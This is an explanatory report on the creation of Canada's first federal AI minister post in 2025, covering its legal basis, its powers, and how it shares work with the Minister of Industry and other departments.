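# The creation of Canada's Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation in 2025

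## Federal responsibility for AI in Canada before May 2025

On 13 May 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney created Canada's first federal cabinet post for artificial intelligence. He appointed Evan Solomon, a former journalist who had just entered Parliament, as Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Carney also made him responsible for the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario (FedDev Ontario).

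By the time it appointed an AI minister, the federal government had been funding AI research since 2017 and had spent two and a half years trying to pass a law on AI. Most of that work belonged to one minister, the head of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), whose legal name is still the Department of Industry. The new minister therefore took up work that a colleague was already responsible for, which is fairly common in Canadian cabinets.

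### How a prime minister makes a cabinet post

The prime minister's powers come from convention and do not appear in the legal texts of the constitution. Conventions are settled practices that bind politicians, although courts do not enforce them. They allow a prime minister to create, merge and abolish ministerial roles, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *From Just a Title to Minister of Everything* (2021).

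*Cabinet formation*, a briefing for the incoming prime minister from the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, describes the size of cabinet, the choice of ministers and the division of work among them as the prime minister's "exclusive personal prerogative". Neither cabinet nor Parliament has to approve the arrangement, as long as it fits existing legislation. A prime minister can give one person two posts, split a portfolio among several people, or put a new working title on an old legal one. For example, the head of ISED is legally the Minister of Industry, but before 13 May 2025 the title in daily use was Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry.

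Statute limits a prime minister's freedom to create ministerial posts. Twenty-five posts are mandatory because the acts that set up particular departments require a minister to preside over them. These include industry but not AI, since no act of Parliament sets up a department for AI. A minister can also draw a ministerial salary only in a position listed in the Salaries Act, which has 39 besides the prime minister's own. Fourteen of these are optional, and three of the fourteen have no title attached, so a prime minister can use them for posts that nobody foresaw when Parliament passed the act.

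Ministers can have very different resources and powers. A departmental minister, such as the minister of finance, health or industry, presides over a department, directs its public servants and exercises powers that Parliament has granted by statute.

Other ministers sit in cabinet without a department of their own. Under the Government of Canada's *Salaries Act* (1985), as Parliament amended it in 2018, the cabinet can order an existing department to support such a minister, who then uses its staff and services while another minister remains its head. Justin Trudeau's government wanted what the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Salaries Act* calls a "one-tier" ministry, with no administrative distinctions between ministers. His July 2018 cabinet shuffle added several new ministers, including Bill Blair for border security and organized crime, but created no new departments, according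 to The Hill Times' *No new departments will be created in wake of cabinet shuffle* (2018).

The arrangement is cheap and quick, but by 2025 Privy Council Office officials had reservations about it. They warned in the Government of Canada briefing that sharing a portfolio among several ministers of equal status can cause confusion and friction over who holds the legal authority, because the minister who heads the department often has to delegate powers to the others.

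In Carney's government, a secretary of state is a junior minister who assists a cabinet minister with one part of a portfolio, such as labour or defence procurement. Secretaries of state are not members of cabinet but may attend when their subject comes up, according to the official wording quoted in StrategyCorp's *Carney Revamps Cabinet* (2025). They also lack the budget powers of full ministers. Jean Chrétien's government used the title from 1993 to 2003 and Stephen Harper's used it briefly in 2007 and 2008, but Justin Trudeau appointed no secretaries of state. When Carney revived the title in May 2025, he could presumably have assigned AI to a secretary of state under the Minister of Industry, but he gave it to a cabinet minister instead.

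In many countries a "ministry" is a department, with offices and a staff. In Canada the word often means all the ministers who serve under one prime minister, as in the title of the Prime Minister of Canada's *Swearing-in of the 30th Canadian Ministry* (2025). A ministry in this sense is larger than the cabinet because it also includes junior ministers. Carney's had 38 members in May 2025, according to The Hill Times' *Carney taps host of new MPs to 28-member cabinet*. The word also has a narrower legal sense in the Government of Canada's *Ministries and Ministers of State Act* (1985), which allows for a "ministry of State", a special part of the public service that develops policy under its own minister.

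When the press referred to a "new AI ministry", readers could easily picture an organisation that did not exist. The headline of The Hill Times' *Researcher, advocacy group hoping for ‘cabinet co-ordination’ on digital files* used "ministry" in this way, although the article made clear that Solomon had no dedicated department.

### What the innovation minister held

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada is a large department with a wide remit. Its *Ministerial transition book* (2025), a briefing that officials prepared in March 2025 for their new minister, put the department's budget for the coming year at about $8 billion and its workforce at 6,168 full-time positions. Officials described AI as a research program, as a subject of marketplace law alongside copyright and bankruptcy, and as an industry handled by the same branch as cars and steel. Building AI infrastructure while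 promoting AI safety was second among eight departmental priorities. The department was also used to serving more than one minister, since its communications branch worked for five.

The oldest federal AI program was the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which began with $125 million in the 2017 budget and was meant to keep scientists in Canada. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) counts it as the first funded national AI strategy in the world. Its main result was three research institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. A second phase of more than $443 million, which the innovation minister launched in June 2022, continued to support researchers and added money for turning research into products. A further $174 million followed in autumn 2024, all of it for commercial work by the institutes and by five federally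 funded business networks, the Global Innovation Clusters. By then, much of the program had become industrial policy. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025) puts the total funding at roughly $742 million.

The government had much less success with legislation. In June 2022 François-Philippe Champagne, innovation minister from 2021 to March 2025, introduced Bill C-27, which contained three proposed acts. Two dealt with privacy in the private sector. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have been Canada's first statute on AI.

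The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act centred on "high-impact" systems. Burns, Gittens and colleagues, lawyers who followed the bill, listed physical and psychological harm among the dangers it addressed. People responsible for an AI system would have had to assess whether it was high-impact, and the minister would have enforced the act alongside a new AI and Data Commissioner. The law firm BLG pointed out in *The AIDA companion document* (2023) that the government left the definition of "high-impact" and other core concepts to later regulations. Members of Parliament therefore had to debate the duties without knowing which systems they would apply to. According to Michalsons' *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act Canada*, the act would not have applied to government institutions, or to AI under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies.

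The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) shows that the bill moved slowly. The House of Commons took ten months to give it second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle. A committee then considered the bill at 34 meetings between September 2023 and September 2024 without sending it back to the House. The parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, and every unfinished bill died. Two days later, the law firm DLA Piper told clients in *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) that "Canada's federal privacy regime will remain as-is for the foreseeable future."

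The federal government still relied on separate general laws that applied to AI, including those on privacy, copyright and crime. It also had a voluntary code of conduct from 2023 for companies that develop or manage advanced generative systems.

Spending went better than legislation. The federal budget of 2024 set aside $2 billion for computing power, the specialised chips and data centres that AI developers need. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada divides the resulting Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which the government launched in December 2024, into three parts:

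- up to $1 billion for public supercomputing, of which $705 million was for one large Canadian-owned system;
- $700 million for a competition to expand private-sector computing capacity;
- up to $300 million to help Canadian businesses and innovators pay for computing time.

The same budget included another $400 million for AI. Half went through the regional development agencies, which include FedDev Ontario, to help AI start-ups and speed up AI adoption. Small and medium-sized businesses got $100 million through the federal National Research Council, and $50 million was for workers whose jobs AI affects.

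The last $50 million, over five years, paid for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024. The institute studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. It funds outside experts to do some of this research, and the National Research Council does the rest. The institute does not regulate AI, so it did not fill the regulatory gap that Bill C-27 left two months later.

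### Files in other hands

The Treasury Board and its staff in the Treasury Board Secretariat, rather than the innovation minister, were responsible for the government's own use of AI. The board is the cabinet committee that manages the public service. In March 2025 the secretariat published the first AI strategy for the federal public service, a plan for how departments should adopt AI.

Trudeau created the post of Minister of Digital Government in July 2018 and made its holder responsible for Shared Services Canada, which runs the government's computer systems, and the Treasury Board Secretariat's digital programs. Scott Brison and Jane Philpott each held the post together with the presidency of the Treasury Board. Joyce Murray then held it on its own until October 2021, when Trudeau abolished it and returned Shared Services Canada to the minister for public procurement. The job concerned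 the government's own technology and had little to do with AI companies or AI law, so it is only a partial forerunner of Solomon's. Its abolition after a little over three years shows that a digital post can be short-lived when it depends on the prime minister's choice.

Responsibility for culture was also separate. The heritage minister was responsible for the Broadcasting Act and the innovation minister for the Telecommunications Act, while the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission regulated under both. Another bill, C-63, addressed dangerous content on internet platforms, known as online harms, and would have created a digital safety commission. It came from outside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

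Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thought this division had caused real confusion. He told The Wire Report in May 2025 that the proposed digital safety commission and the AI rules in Bill C-27 were both meant to deal with platforms' algorithms and content moderation. Two departments had proposed different approaches to the same problem, each with its own regulator. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia, a group that campaigns on internet policy, made a similar complaint, saying that confusion resulted when the heritage or justice department led a file alone.

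Bills C-27 and C-63 both died in January 2025, according to HR Insider's *Year in review 2025 Canadian digital policy*. Neither regulator was ever set up, so nobody can say how badly they would have conflicted. The complaint is still plausible from the text of the bills. Because "high-impact" was left to be defined by regulation, it would have been hard to tell in advance where the AI rules stopped and the online harms rules began. Martin-Bariteau blamed a lack of coordination in cabinet. A new minister can fix that only if the other ministers give up some authority or agree to be coordinated. Martin-Bariteau also asked whether the two bills, if reintroduced, would go to the AI minister or stay where they had been.

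### The cabinet of March 2025

Carney, a former governor of the Bank of Canada, won the Liberal Party leadership after Trudeau announced his departure, and took office on 14 March 2025. His first cabinet had 24 members including himself, down from 37 under Trudeau, and he said it would focus on the trade war with the United States and economic growth. Champagne moved from innovation to finance. BetaKit's *Anita Anand named innovation minister, Champagne moved to finance* (2025) gave his record as innovation minister a mixed review, citing large investments but also an AI policy "that was never signed into law".

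Anita Anand succeeded François-Philippe Champagne as Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry and took over all of ISED's AI work. No minister in that cabinet had AI in their title. FedDev Ontario, which had briefly had its own minister, also returned to the innovation minister's portfolio.

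## The appointment of 13 May 2025 and the reasons given for it

Anand held the innovation post for only two months. Carney called an election soon after taking office, and the Liberals won it on 28 April 2025 without a majority. In early May, subject to recounts, they had 169 of the 172 seats they needed to control the House of Commons (EY, 2025). They would therefore need votes from another party to pass any new law on AI, but Carney could create a cabinet post without those votes, and he did so fifteen days after the election.

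The ministry that took office on 13 May had 28 cabinet ministers besides Carney, and ten secretaries of state. Carney called this cabinet smaller and more focused than those of previous governments. It was smaller than Trudeau's last cabinet but larger than the one Carney had picked in March. Reevely, Osman and Smith (2025), in *What Mark Carney’s cabinet picks say about his plans for Canada’s economy*, counted 15 new faces, with newcomers in many of the economic jobs. Solomon had won his seat, Toronto Centre, only two weeks earlier, but he was not the only first-time MP to go straight into cabinet.

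Carney divided the old post of Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry in two. Mélanie Joly, foreign minister since 2021, became Minister of Industry and in effect traded jobs with Anand. Solomon became Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. The word "science" no longer appeared in either title, or in any other on the list that the Prime Minister's Office published that day.

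It was harder to tell how the two ministers would divide the work. BetaKit's *Mélanie Joly, Evan Solomon to run newly split Industry and Innovation portfolios* described carrying out the Liberals' $2.5 billion promise on data centres and broadband as Solomon's job. Reevely and colleagues expected Joly to run "key innovation programs". The Canadian Telecommunications Association congratulated Joly and promised to work with her, so the phone companies evidently assumed "digital innovation" did not include them. All of them were relying on the job titles. The orders in council of the same day dealt with the legal side, but the announcement did not describe either minister's duties.

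Solomon's second title was easier to explain. Carney once again gave each of the seven regional development agencies its own minister. Joly took the one for Quebec, and Solomon, a Toronto MP, took FedDev Ontario. Unlike the AI post, which had no department, this job came with an existing organisation. FedDev Ontario's *Welcome letter from the President to the Minister, May 2025* (2025) greeted him on behalf of its executive team and staff. The job also had some connection to AI, because the 2024 budget gave the regional agencies a share of its AI money.

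### A first for Canada

The Canadian Press' *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025) correctly describes Solomon as the first federal AI minister, since no earlier member of Canada's federal cabinet had AI in their title. Other countries had AI ministers before Canada did.

The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister of state for AI in October 2017, more than seven years before Solomon took office. By then, the post's title had expanded to include the digital economy and remote work. *Canada’s Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation*, by the consultancy MNP Digital, still included the Emirati ministry among similar organisations that other countries had "recently formed".

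Britain followed in 2023, when Viscount Camrose became minister for AI and intellectual property. He was a junior minister outside the cabinet, in a new department for science, innovation and technology. Canada's minister had a seat in cabinet but no department. Germany went further in the same month as Canada. It set up a digital ministry to increase AI adoption and strengthen the country's control over its own technology, according to GovInsider's *Canada appoints first AI minister*.

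### What Carney said

The announcement of 13 May contains an aim for the whole government, to build "the strongest economy in the G7", and a list of names and titles, but no reason for having an AI minister.

Carney did not mention AI or Solomon in his opening remarks to reporters. The Prime Minister's Office's transcript, *Remarks following the swearing-in ceremony of members of the new Canadian Ministry*, covers American tariffs, trade between provinces, a tax cut, border officers, bail and factory-built housing. In the answers to reporters' questions that BetaKit quoted, Carney talked about an "industrial transformation" of the economy, but named Joly as the minister helping to lead it.

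Asked about priorities, Carney told reporters to wait for the Speech from the Throne on 27 May, which would set out the government's plans, but said they could guess its contents from the campaign. His campaign statements are also the best source for his reasons. He said then that AI would be a key pillar of his plan to transform the economy and that it needed more investment, according to Queen's University's *Available Expert* (2025), a note offering one of the university's researchers for interviews.

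The fullest version of the argument is in the Liberal platform, *Canada Strong*. Freezenet's blog post *The Liberal Party Platform Examined*, which graded the platform F-minus, quotes the passage at length. The Liberals wrote that Canada had made some of the most important advances in AI and then had "fallen behind in important ways". They argued that AI would take over repetitive tasks and free workers for more valuable ones. It would also make companies, especially smaller ones, more competitive and let government deliver services faster and at lower cost. These changes would raise productivity, and with it wages and living standards.

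The promises that went with this argument were fairly specific. VoteMate's *Technology and the digital economy platforms* (2025), a comparison of the parties' positions, quotes most of them, and Hemmadi (2025), in *The Conservatives and Liberals offer totally different visions for AI*, reported the costs:

- $2.5 billion over two fiscal years for digital infrastructure, including data centres and rural broadband, on top of the $2 billion compute strategy;
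- a 20% tax credit for small and medium-sized businesses that adopt AI, if they could show that they were adding jobs;
- bigger programs at Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii, to connect researchers and start-ups with businesses that might use their work;
- an Office of Digital Transformation "at the centre of government", which would find and buy technology for public services, including AI to clear backlogs;
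- real-time tracking of AI's effects on the economy.

Freezenet also quotes a training benefit of up to $15,000 for mid-career workers in certain sectors, including AI. The Liberals budgeted $100 million a year for the tax credit. At a 20% rate, that would support about $500 million of business spending on AI a year.

The Conservatives gave voters a real alternative by proposing to cut $2.28 billion from existing AI programs. They didn't name the programs, but Hemmadi found that the figures matched almost exactly what the Liberals had set aside in the 2024 budget. Regulation hardly came up in the campaign, though the Liberals promised to criminalize distributing sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos, without the consent of the person shown. After more than two years of work on Bill C-27, the Liberals now argued for AI almost entirely on the basis of growth and efficiency.

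The platform explains fairly well why Carney's government cared about AI, but it does much less to explain why AI needed its own minister. VoteMate and Freezenet quote no promise to create one, and several of the AI promises they do quote would normally fall to somebody else. Tax credits belong to the finance minister and criminal offences to the justice minister. The Office of Digital Transformation looked like a job for Joël Lightbound, the new minister of government transformation, or for the Treasury Board. Canadian Government Executive, a magazine about public administration, traced the idea of that office to the public service's AI strategy of March 2025, which had called for a centre of expertise on AI. That leaves data centres and the three institutes as the most obvious work for Solomon, and ISED was already handling both.

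### What others inferred

Carney had not explained the post, so other people did, and many of them called it a "signal". Tuck (2025), in the National Post report *'We have not kept pace'*, called the appointment a signal that better technology would be central to reviving a sluggish economy. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told The Wire Report that it was a strong signal about the government's priorities.

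Benjamin Bergen, president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, which represents technology companies, gave the most complete explanation of the appointment. He told The Canadian Press that Canadians had been "world leaders in AI research" but had struggled to adopt the technology and to turn that strength into wealth. He took the new post as a sign that the country now had a chance to do so. This is the usual explanation for the post. It is close to the platform's language about commercialization, so it may well be what Carney had in mind, but it comes from an industry lobbyist.

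Bergen had also told Hemmadi before the election that, as a condition, the tax credit and the government's purchasing office should require buyers to choose Canadian AI companies wherever possible. Neither promise included such a rule. Without one, federal money could speed up adoption and still end up abroad. Ottawa had already awarded $240 million to Cohere, a Toronto AI company. Cohere was to buy computing power from a data centre that the American firm CoreWeave was building in Canada with Nvidia's chips. A minister could therefore increase adoption while making little progress on commercialization.

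The rank of the post is better evidence of Carney's intentions than most of the commentary. Reevely and colleagues noted that Solomon became a full minister, while defence procurement, a notoriously difficult file, went to a secretary of state. Carney evidently wanted AI to have its own minister in cabinet, but the rank does not show what he expected that minister to achieve.

### Why Solomon

According to Lunau's (2026) profile in The Walrus, *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, Carney himself recruited Solomon to politics. Solomon was then in New York as publisher of GZERO Media, which covers international politics. The two men had known each other since Carney was governor of the Bank of Canada and Solomon was a political journalist in Ottawa. Carney's wife, Diana Fox Carney, had joined GZERO's parent company, Eurasia Group, as a senior adviser in 2021.

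The announcement did not explain why Solomon was chosen as AI minister, but his career suggests a reason. In 1992 he and a friend, Andrew Heintzman, founded *Shift* with about $600. It started as a fiction magazine, became a magazine about digital culture, and had one of the first magazine websites in Canada. He then presented *FutureWorld*, a CBC television series on science, technology and popular culture, before covering books and politics. From 2009 he hosted *Power & Politics*, CBC's main political program. He later worked in talk radio and for CTV, a private network.

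The CBC dismissed Solomon in 2015 after a Toronto Star investigation alleged that he had brokered art sales involving people he covered as a journalist, including Carney. Solomon has said he reached a settlement with the CBC, the terms of which are not public.

His experience of technology came from publishing and interviewing. He had not built AI systems or run a large public organisation. Lunau wrote that Carney had installed "a skilled communicator who has a long association with tech", which seems accurate but incomplete. Skill in communication also fits a job that would involve much persuasion. In a 2024 survey that Lunau cites, only 31% of Canadians said they trusted AI, 19 points below the global average. Michael Geist, who holds a research chair in internet law at the University of Ottawa, called Solomon "smart and tech savvy" and an excellent choice.

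### Early doubts about the post

Geist was much less sure about the job than about Solomon. In an op-ed that week, *Solomon's Choice*, Geist (2025) called it an "impossible job dressed up in ambition". Part of his argument was that federal grants would never be more than a rounding error beside the hundreds of billions of dollars invested in AI worldwide, so a minister who mainly announced funding would fail. He also thought Solomon would have to choose between strict European-style regulation, which could drive companies and capital to the United States, and the lighter American approach, which could leave Canadians without protection from real harms.

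The rest of Geist's argument was about the post itself and would apply to any holder. ISED, which had handled AI policy, now answered to Joly. Steven Guilbeault's heritage department had a large role in copyright, which matters a lot to AI companies because they train their systems on material from the internet. Public Safety, Justice and the Treasury Board also had interests. Geist predicted that AI would gradually become a "shared responsibility", with long delays while officials sought consensus and protected their own departments' authority. A new minister might take the lead, or might equally become one more participant in the negotiation.

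Martin-Bariteau had a similar worry about the government's own use of AI. He told The Canadian Press that it was unclear who would now be in charge of it, with Lightbound at government transformation and Shafqat Ali at the Treasury Board. He welcomed the new post but would not fully celebrate until he knew who was responsible for what. He told The Wire Report, in an interview that The Hill Times republished, that the answer would have to wait for the mandate letters. Carney sent a single letter to all his ministers on 21 May.

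Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia liked the new ministerial post for a different reason: he thought it was good "to create a bit more space" between AI and ISED. He also wanted a thorough public consultation before any new attempt at regulation. The separation may appeal to a group that campaigns for internet users because ISED's job is to help companies grow, and under Bill C-27 its minister would also have enforced the rules on AI.

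Ryan Grant, who works on AI and supercomputing at Queen's University, was not overly concerned that Solomon had no department. He reasoned that ISED had followed AI for years, so the minister would have an expanded group of specialists to draw on. He cared more about what they would do. Large computing systems need people who know how to assemble and run them, and such people are scarce everywhere. Grant had once left for the United States because it had "the really big toys".

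Hatfield and Grant both welcomed the change, but their reasons conflicted. Grant expected Solomon to rely on ISED's people, which would leave little distance between AI and ISED. Events soon supported Grant's expectation. Lunau reports that when Solomon consulted the public on a new AI strategy in September 2025, the consultation ran through ISED and lasted thirty days. OpenMedia was among more than 120 groups and individuals who signed an open letter at the end of October, objecting that the questions put business interests first and asking the government for more time.

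## The post's legal powers and its place beside the Minister of Industry

Carney's announcement gave Solomon his title, but his salary, staff and powers came from the Salaries Act and from orders in council, which the Governor General makes on the advice of ministers. Three orders from 2025 define most of his position. One gave him powers over FedDev Ontario that had belonged to the Minister of Industry. The other two concern AI and gave him the help of existing departments but no new powers.

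### A salary without a named post

No position listed in the Salaries Act has AI in its title. The current list ends with paragraph 4.1(3)(z.9), which adds "three additional ministers appointed by commission under the Great Seal". A commission is the formal document that appoints a minister, and the Great Seal authenticates it.

Solomon almost certainly holds one of the three positions for additional ministers. His commission would confirm this, but the orders also provide good evidence. They give him a supporting department under section 5 of the act, which applies only to the ministers in paragraphs (z.4) to (z.9). Those paragraphs cover the three additional ministers and the ministers of La Francophonie, Science, Small Business and Tourism, and Sport and Persons with Disabilities. The orders use none of those four titles for Solomon.

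An additional minister earns the same ministerial salary as the minister of finance. Parliament set it at $67,800 for 2004–05, and it rises each year with large private-sector wage settlements. The missing title therefore doesn't reduce Solomon's pay, but it does make his post easy to end, because a later prime minister could use the same place for a different subject without asking Parliament to change the act. The FedDev Ontario job could not have provided the salary, since the current list includes no regional development agency.

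### What a supporting department provides

The Government of Canada's *An Act to amend the Salaries Act* (2018) added section 5 and created eight new salaried positions, including the three without titles. The section gives the cabinet two ways to designate a supporting department. Under subsection 5(1), the department supports the minister's work in general, and the minister "may" use its services and facilities. Under subsection 5(3), it supports only the responsibilities that the order lists, and for those the minister "must" use it. Either way, the minister can delegate powers to the department's officials, but this is of limited use because ministers can delegate only powers they already have, and a designation doesn't create any.

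Spending depends on a second minister, who heads the supporting department and may delegate certain powers under the Financial Administration Act, the main law on federal spending. The most important are the power to certify under section 34 that a supplier has delivered what the government ordered, or that a grant recipient is eligible, and the power to then request the payment under section 33. Most of the other powers that may be delegated concern debts to the government.

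The list covers the payment of a grant, but not the earlier decisions to set up a program and choose who gets the money. The head of the department doesn't have to delegate anything, and section 5 doesn't require her to publish any delegation she makes.

Purchasing powers belong to the Minister of Public Works and Government Services, which is the legal title of Joël Lightbound's post. Lightbound can delegate them to Mélanie Joly, the Minister of Industry, who can then pass them on to Solomon. Solomon might therefore need the agreement of both ministers to sign a large contract for computing equipment himself.

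### Two departments, then one

On 13 May 2025, Solomon got two supporting departments. The Canada Gazette's *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage* (2025, P.C. 2025-481), made under subsection 5(1), does not divide the work between them, so he could have asked either for help with any part of his job. This could obviously have caused confusion over copyright, because both departments worked on it.

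An earlier order for the same two departments was more precise. In November 2019, Joly was Trudeau's Minister of Economic Development and Official Languages, and she also needed borrowed staff. The Minister of Justice's *Order Designating the Department of (1) Canadian Heritage; (2) Industry* (2019) assigned Canadian Heritage to her work on official languages and Industry to everything else, so officials could tell which department should handle a file. Joly borrowed ISED's staff under that order and later became head of the department that lends them.

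Canadian Heritage supported Solomon for only 51 days. On 3 July 2025 a new order, P.C. 2025-571, repealed the first one and designated the Department of Industry, headed by Joly, as his only supporting department. The Canada Gazette's *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister* (2025) gives no reason for the change. Canadian Heritage may have had little to do for an AI minister, or the government may have wanted to avoid an overlap that the 2019 order had dealt with by dividing the work. The new order was still in force on 14 June 2026, according to the consolidated text of the Government of Canada's *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister* (2025).

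### The powers over FedDev Ontario

The order on FedDev Ontario, P.C. 2025-486, also dates from 13 May but was made under a different law, the Public Service Rearrangement and Transfer of Duties Act. The Canada Gazette's *Order Transferring from the Minister of Industry to the Minister* (2025) transfers to Solomon all the "powers, duties and functions" that the Minister of Industry had in relation to the agency, so he did not need Joly's permission to use them.

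FedDev Ontario's officials prepared their own *Briefing materials for the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation* (2025). The House of Commons of Canada's *Roles* page also lists Solomon's AI and FedDev Ontario roles separately, both starting on 13 May.

The transfer act also allows the cabinet to move control of part of the public service from one minister to another, so Carney could have put some of ISED's AI staff under Solomon without going to Parliament. This would have been harder than moving FedDev Ontario, which has its own president, staff and budget, because AI work was spread across several ISED programs. There was also no AI statute with powers to transfer, since Bill C-27 had died.

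### A worked example

Suppose that a software company in Waterloo, in southern Ontario, applies for two kinds of federal help. It wants a FedDev Ontario grant to bring an AI product to market. It also wants money from ISED's AI Compute Access Fund, the part of the 2024 compute strategy that helps businesses pay for computing time. The law treats the two applications differently:

| | FedDev Ontario grant | AI Compute Access Fund payment |
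|---|---|---|
| Minister with authority | Solomon | Joly |
| Staff who assess the application | FedDev Ontario officials | ISED officials |
| Who can approve the award | Solomon, or officials acting for him | Joly, or officials acting for her |
| Who can sign for the payment | Solomon, or officials acting for him | Joly, or officials acting for her; Solomon only if she delegates the power |

The company would probably deal with officials in both cases, since ministers delegate most routine decisions. A delegation can remain in force after the minister who signed it leaves office. At the end of March 2025, officials at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada were still handling access-to-information requests under an authority that a former minister had approved in May 2021, according to the department's *2024–2025 Annual Report on the Access to Information Act* (2025).

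The difference would matter if Solomon disagreed with the officials. At FedDev Ontario he could tell them to give AI projects more weight, within the program's rules. At ISED he could ask for a briefing and argue for a different decision, but Joly would make the final decision. Even if she had delegated the payment powers to him, he could use them only after someone acting for her had approved the award.

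The two awards might look the same to the public, since Solomon could announce both and the company would have little reason to ask which minister had the legal authority.

### Sharing ISED

After the May 2025 shuffle, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) supported Joly, Solomon and two secretaries of state, one for small business and tourism and the other for rural development. Its annual report lists two deputy ministers, the senior public servants who run departments, and one associate deputy minister. A minister with a separate department would normally have his own deputy minister, but Solomon shares ISED's with Joly.

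The department had supported more full ministers before. In October 2021 it prepared a briefing book for four incoming ministers, according to a list published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Their portfolios were innovation, tourism, rural economic development, and a combination of trade, small business and economic development. In 2025 the department again supported four politicians, but two of them were secretaries of state rather than full ministers. Solomon therefore competed with fewer ministers of equal rank for officials' time than earlier ministers who relied on the department without heading it. His main competitor, though, was the minister who headed the department.

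AI was already prominent at ISED before Solomon arrived. In the year to March 2025, it was the most common subject of the department's access-to-information requests, accounting for 150 of the 1,481 received. Telecommunications came second with 106. These numbers measure outside interest, much of it from journalists, rather than how many officials worked on AI, but they suggest that Solomon was taking over some of the department's most closely watched work.

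Solomon also uses the press office of ISED, which is another minister's department. In November 2026, almost eighteen months after his appointment, it published *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026), a news release about his talks in Berlin on cooperation with Europe and "AI sovereignty", which roughly means a country's control over the AI it depends on.

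### Who holds the other digital files

"Digital innovation" could mean almost anything involving a computer, but other ministers hold much of the federal government's digital work.

Telecommunications and competition stayed with the Minister of Industry. Joly's predecessors were responsible for the Telecommunications Act, and none of the three orders transferred that responsibility. The Competition Bureau, which investigates anti-competitive conduct, is part of ISED. Solomon has an interest in both subjects because AI companies need fast networks and can become very large, but he is not responsible for either.

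Private-sector privacy law is the clearest case of Solomon taking on work that used to belong to the innovation minister. On 15 June 2026 he introduced Bill C-36, which would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The act would replace a 25-year-old law and allow fines of up to $25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). People would also gain rights against automated decision-making. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026) adds that the bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data.

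François-Philippe Champagne had introduced the privacy parts of Bill C-27 as head of ISED. Solomon introduced their successor, although he headed only a regional agency. A government bill needs the cabinet's support and officials to draft it, and he had both. Parliament Audit reported that the new rules were not expected to take effect until about 2030.

Responsibility for online harms, the subject of the failed Bill C-63, is less clear. Under Trudeau, the bill came from outside ISED, and the orders of 2025 did not assign online harms to Solomon. His privacy bill now connects him to the issue. The government plans a single digital regulator for online safety and privacy, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*, which found that experts were divided on the idea. The independent privacy commissioner would not enforce the new privacy law.

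In 2025 Florian Martin-Bariteau complained that Bills C-27 and C-63 would have created two regulators with overlapping work. A joint regulator would fix part of that problem. The ministers responsible for privacy and online safety would also have to agree on how to run it, unless Carney gave both subjects to the same person.

Most of the responsibility for AI in the public service went to Lightbound on 3 September 2026. *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) announced a new organisation under him. It combines Shared Services Canada, the Canadian Digital Service, and selected functions of the Treasury Board Secretariat and the procurement department. Its first chief executive is Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google.

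Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency* that the new organisation would give public servants a shared set of AI and digital tools and make sure the government bought more from Canadian technology firms. This purchasing bears directly on Solomon's work, but Lightbound's officials, rather than Solomon's, will have most of the influence over whether it favours Canadian AI companies, as Benjamin Bergen had wanted it to.

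In November 2026 the government introduced legislation to establish Lightbound's organisation in law, as part of a budget bill that has passed first reading, according to Morrison (2026), in *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly*. The 2026 budget set aside about $1 billion over five years for IT projects to improve services and make the public service more productive.

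### How much a department would help

Carney created both the AI post and Digital Transformation Canada, but gave only the latter an organisation. *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters newsletter, 2026) approved of bringing policy and money for digital services together, because the existing collection of digital bodies had become "rather unwieldy", and argued that one organisation would have a better chance of coordinating the whole system.

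Solomon makes AI policy, but Joly has legal control of most of the AI money at ISED. She can help him by delegating payment powers and letting officials follow his lead, but she doesn't have to. Privy Council Office officials had warned about this kind of friction before Carney appointed either of them. Joly was a former foreign minister and Solomon a new MP, so he would have been at a disadvantage in a serious disagreement even if the law had not favoured her.

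The case for leaving Solomon at ISED is mostly practical. The department already had a large budget and, as Ryan Grant had pointed out, people who knew AI. A new department would also have taken time to set up. The Liberals promised an office of digital transformation in the spring 2025 campaign and launched it in September 2026, but Parliament had still not passed its legislation that December. If Carney had built an AI department at the same speed, Solomon might have spent more than a year on reporting lines and office space while ISED's AI programs lacked direction.

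A department for AI could have given the minister his own deputy minister and control of the Compute Access Fund. He would still not have been responsible for telecommunications, competition or government purchasing unless Carney had also taken those away from Joly and Lightbound.

The lack of a department seems to limit Solomon more in spending than in making policy. Bill C-36 is good evidence that he could take on major legislation with borrowed staff. For money, he depends on Joly's cooperation, and if she refuses, his main recourse is to appeal to Carney.

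## How the minister's mandate was set

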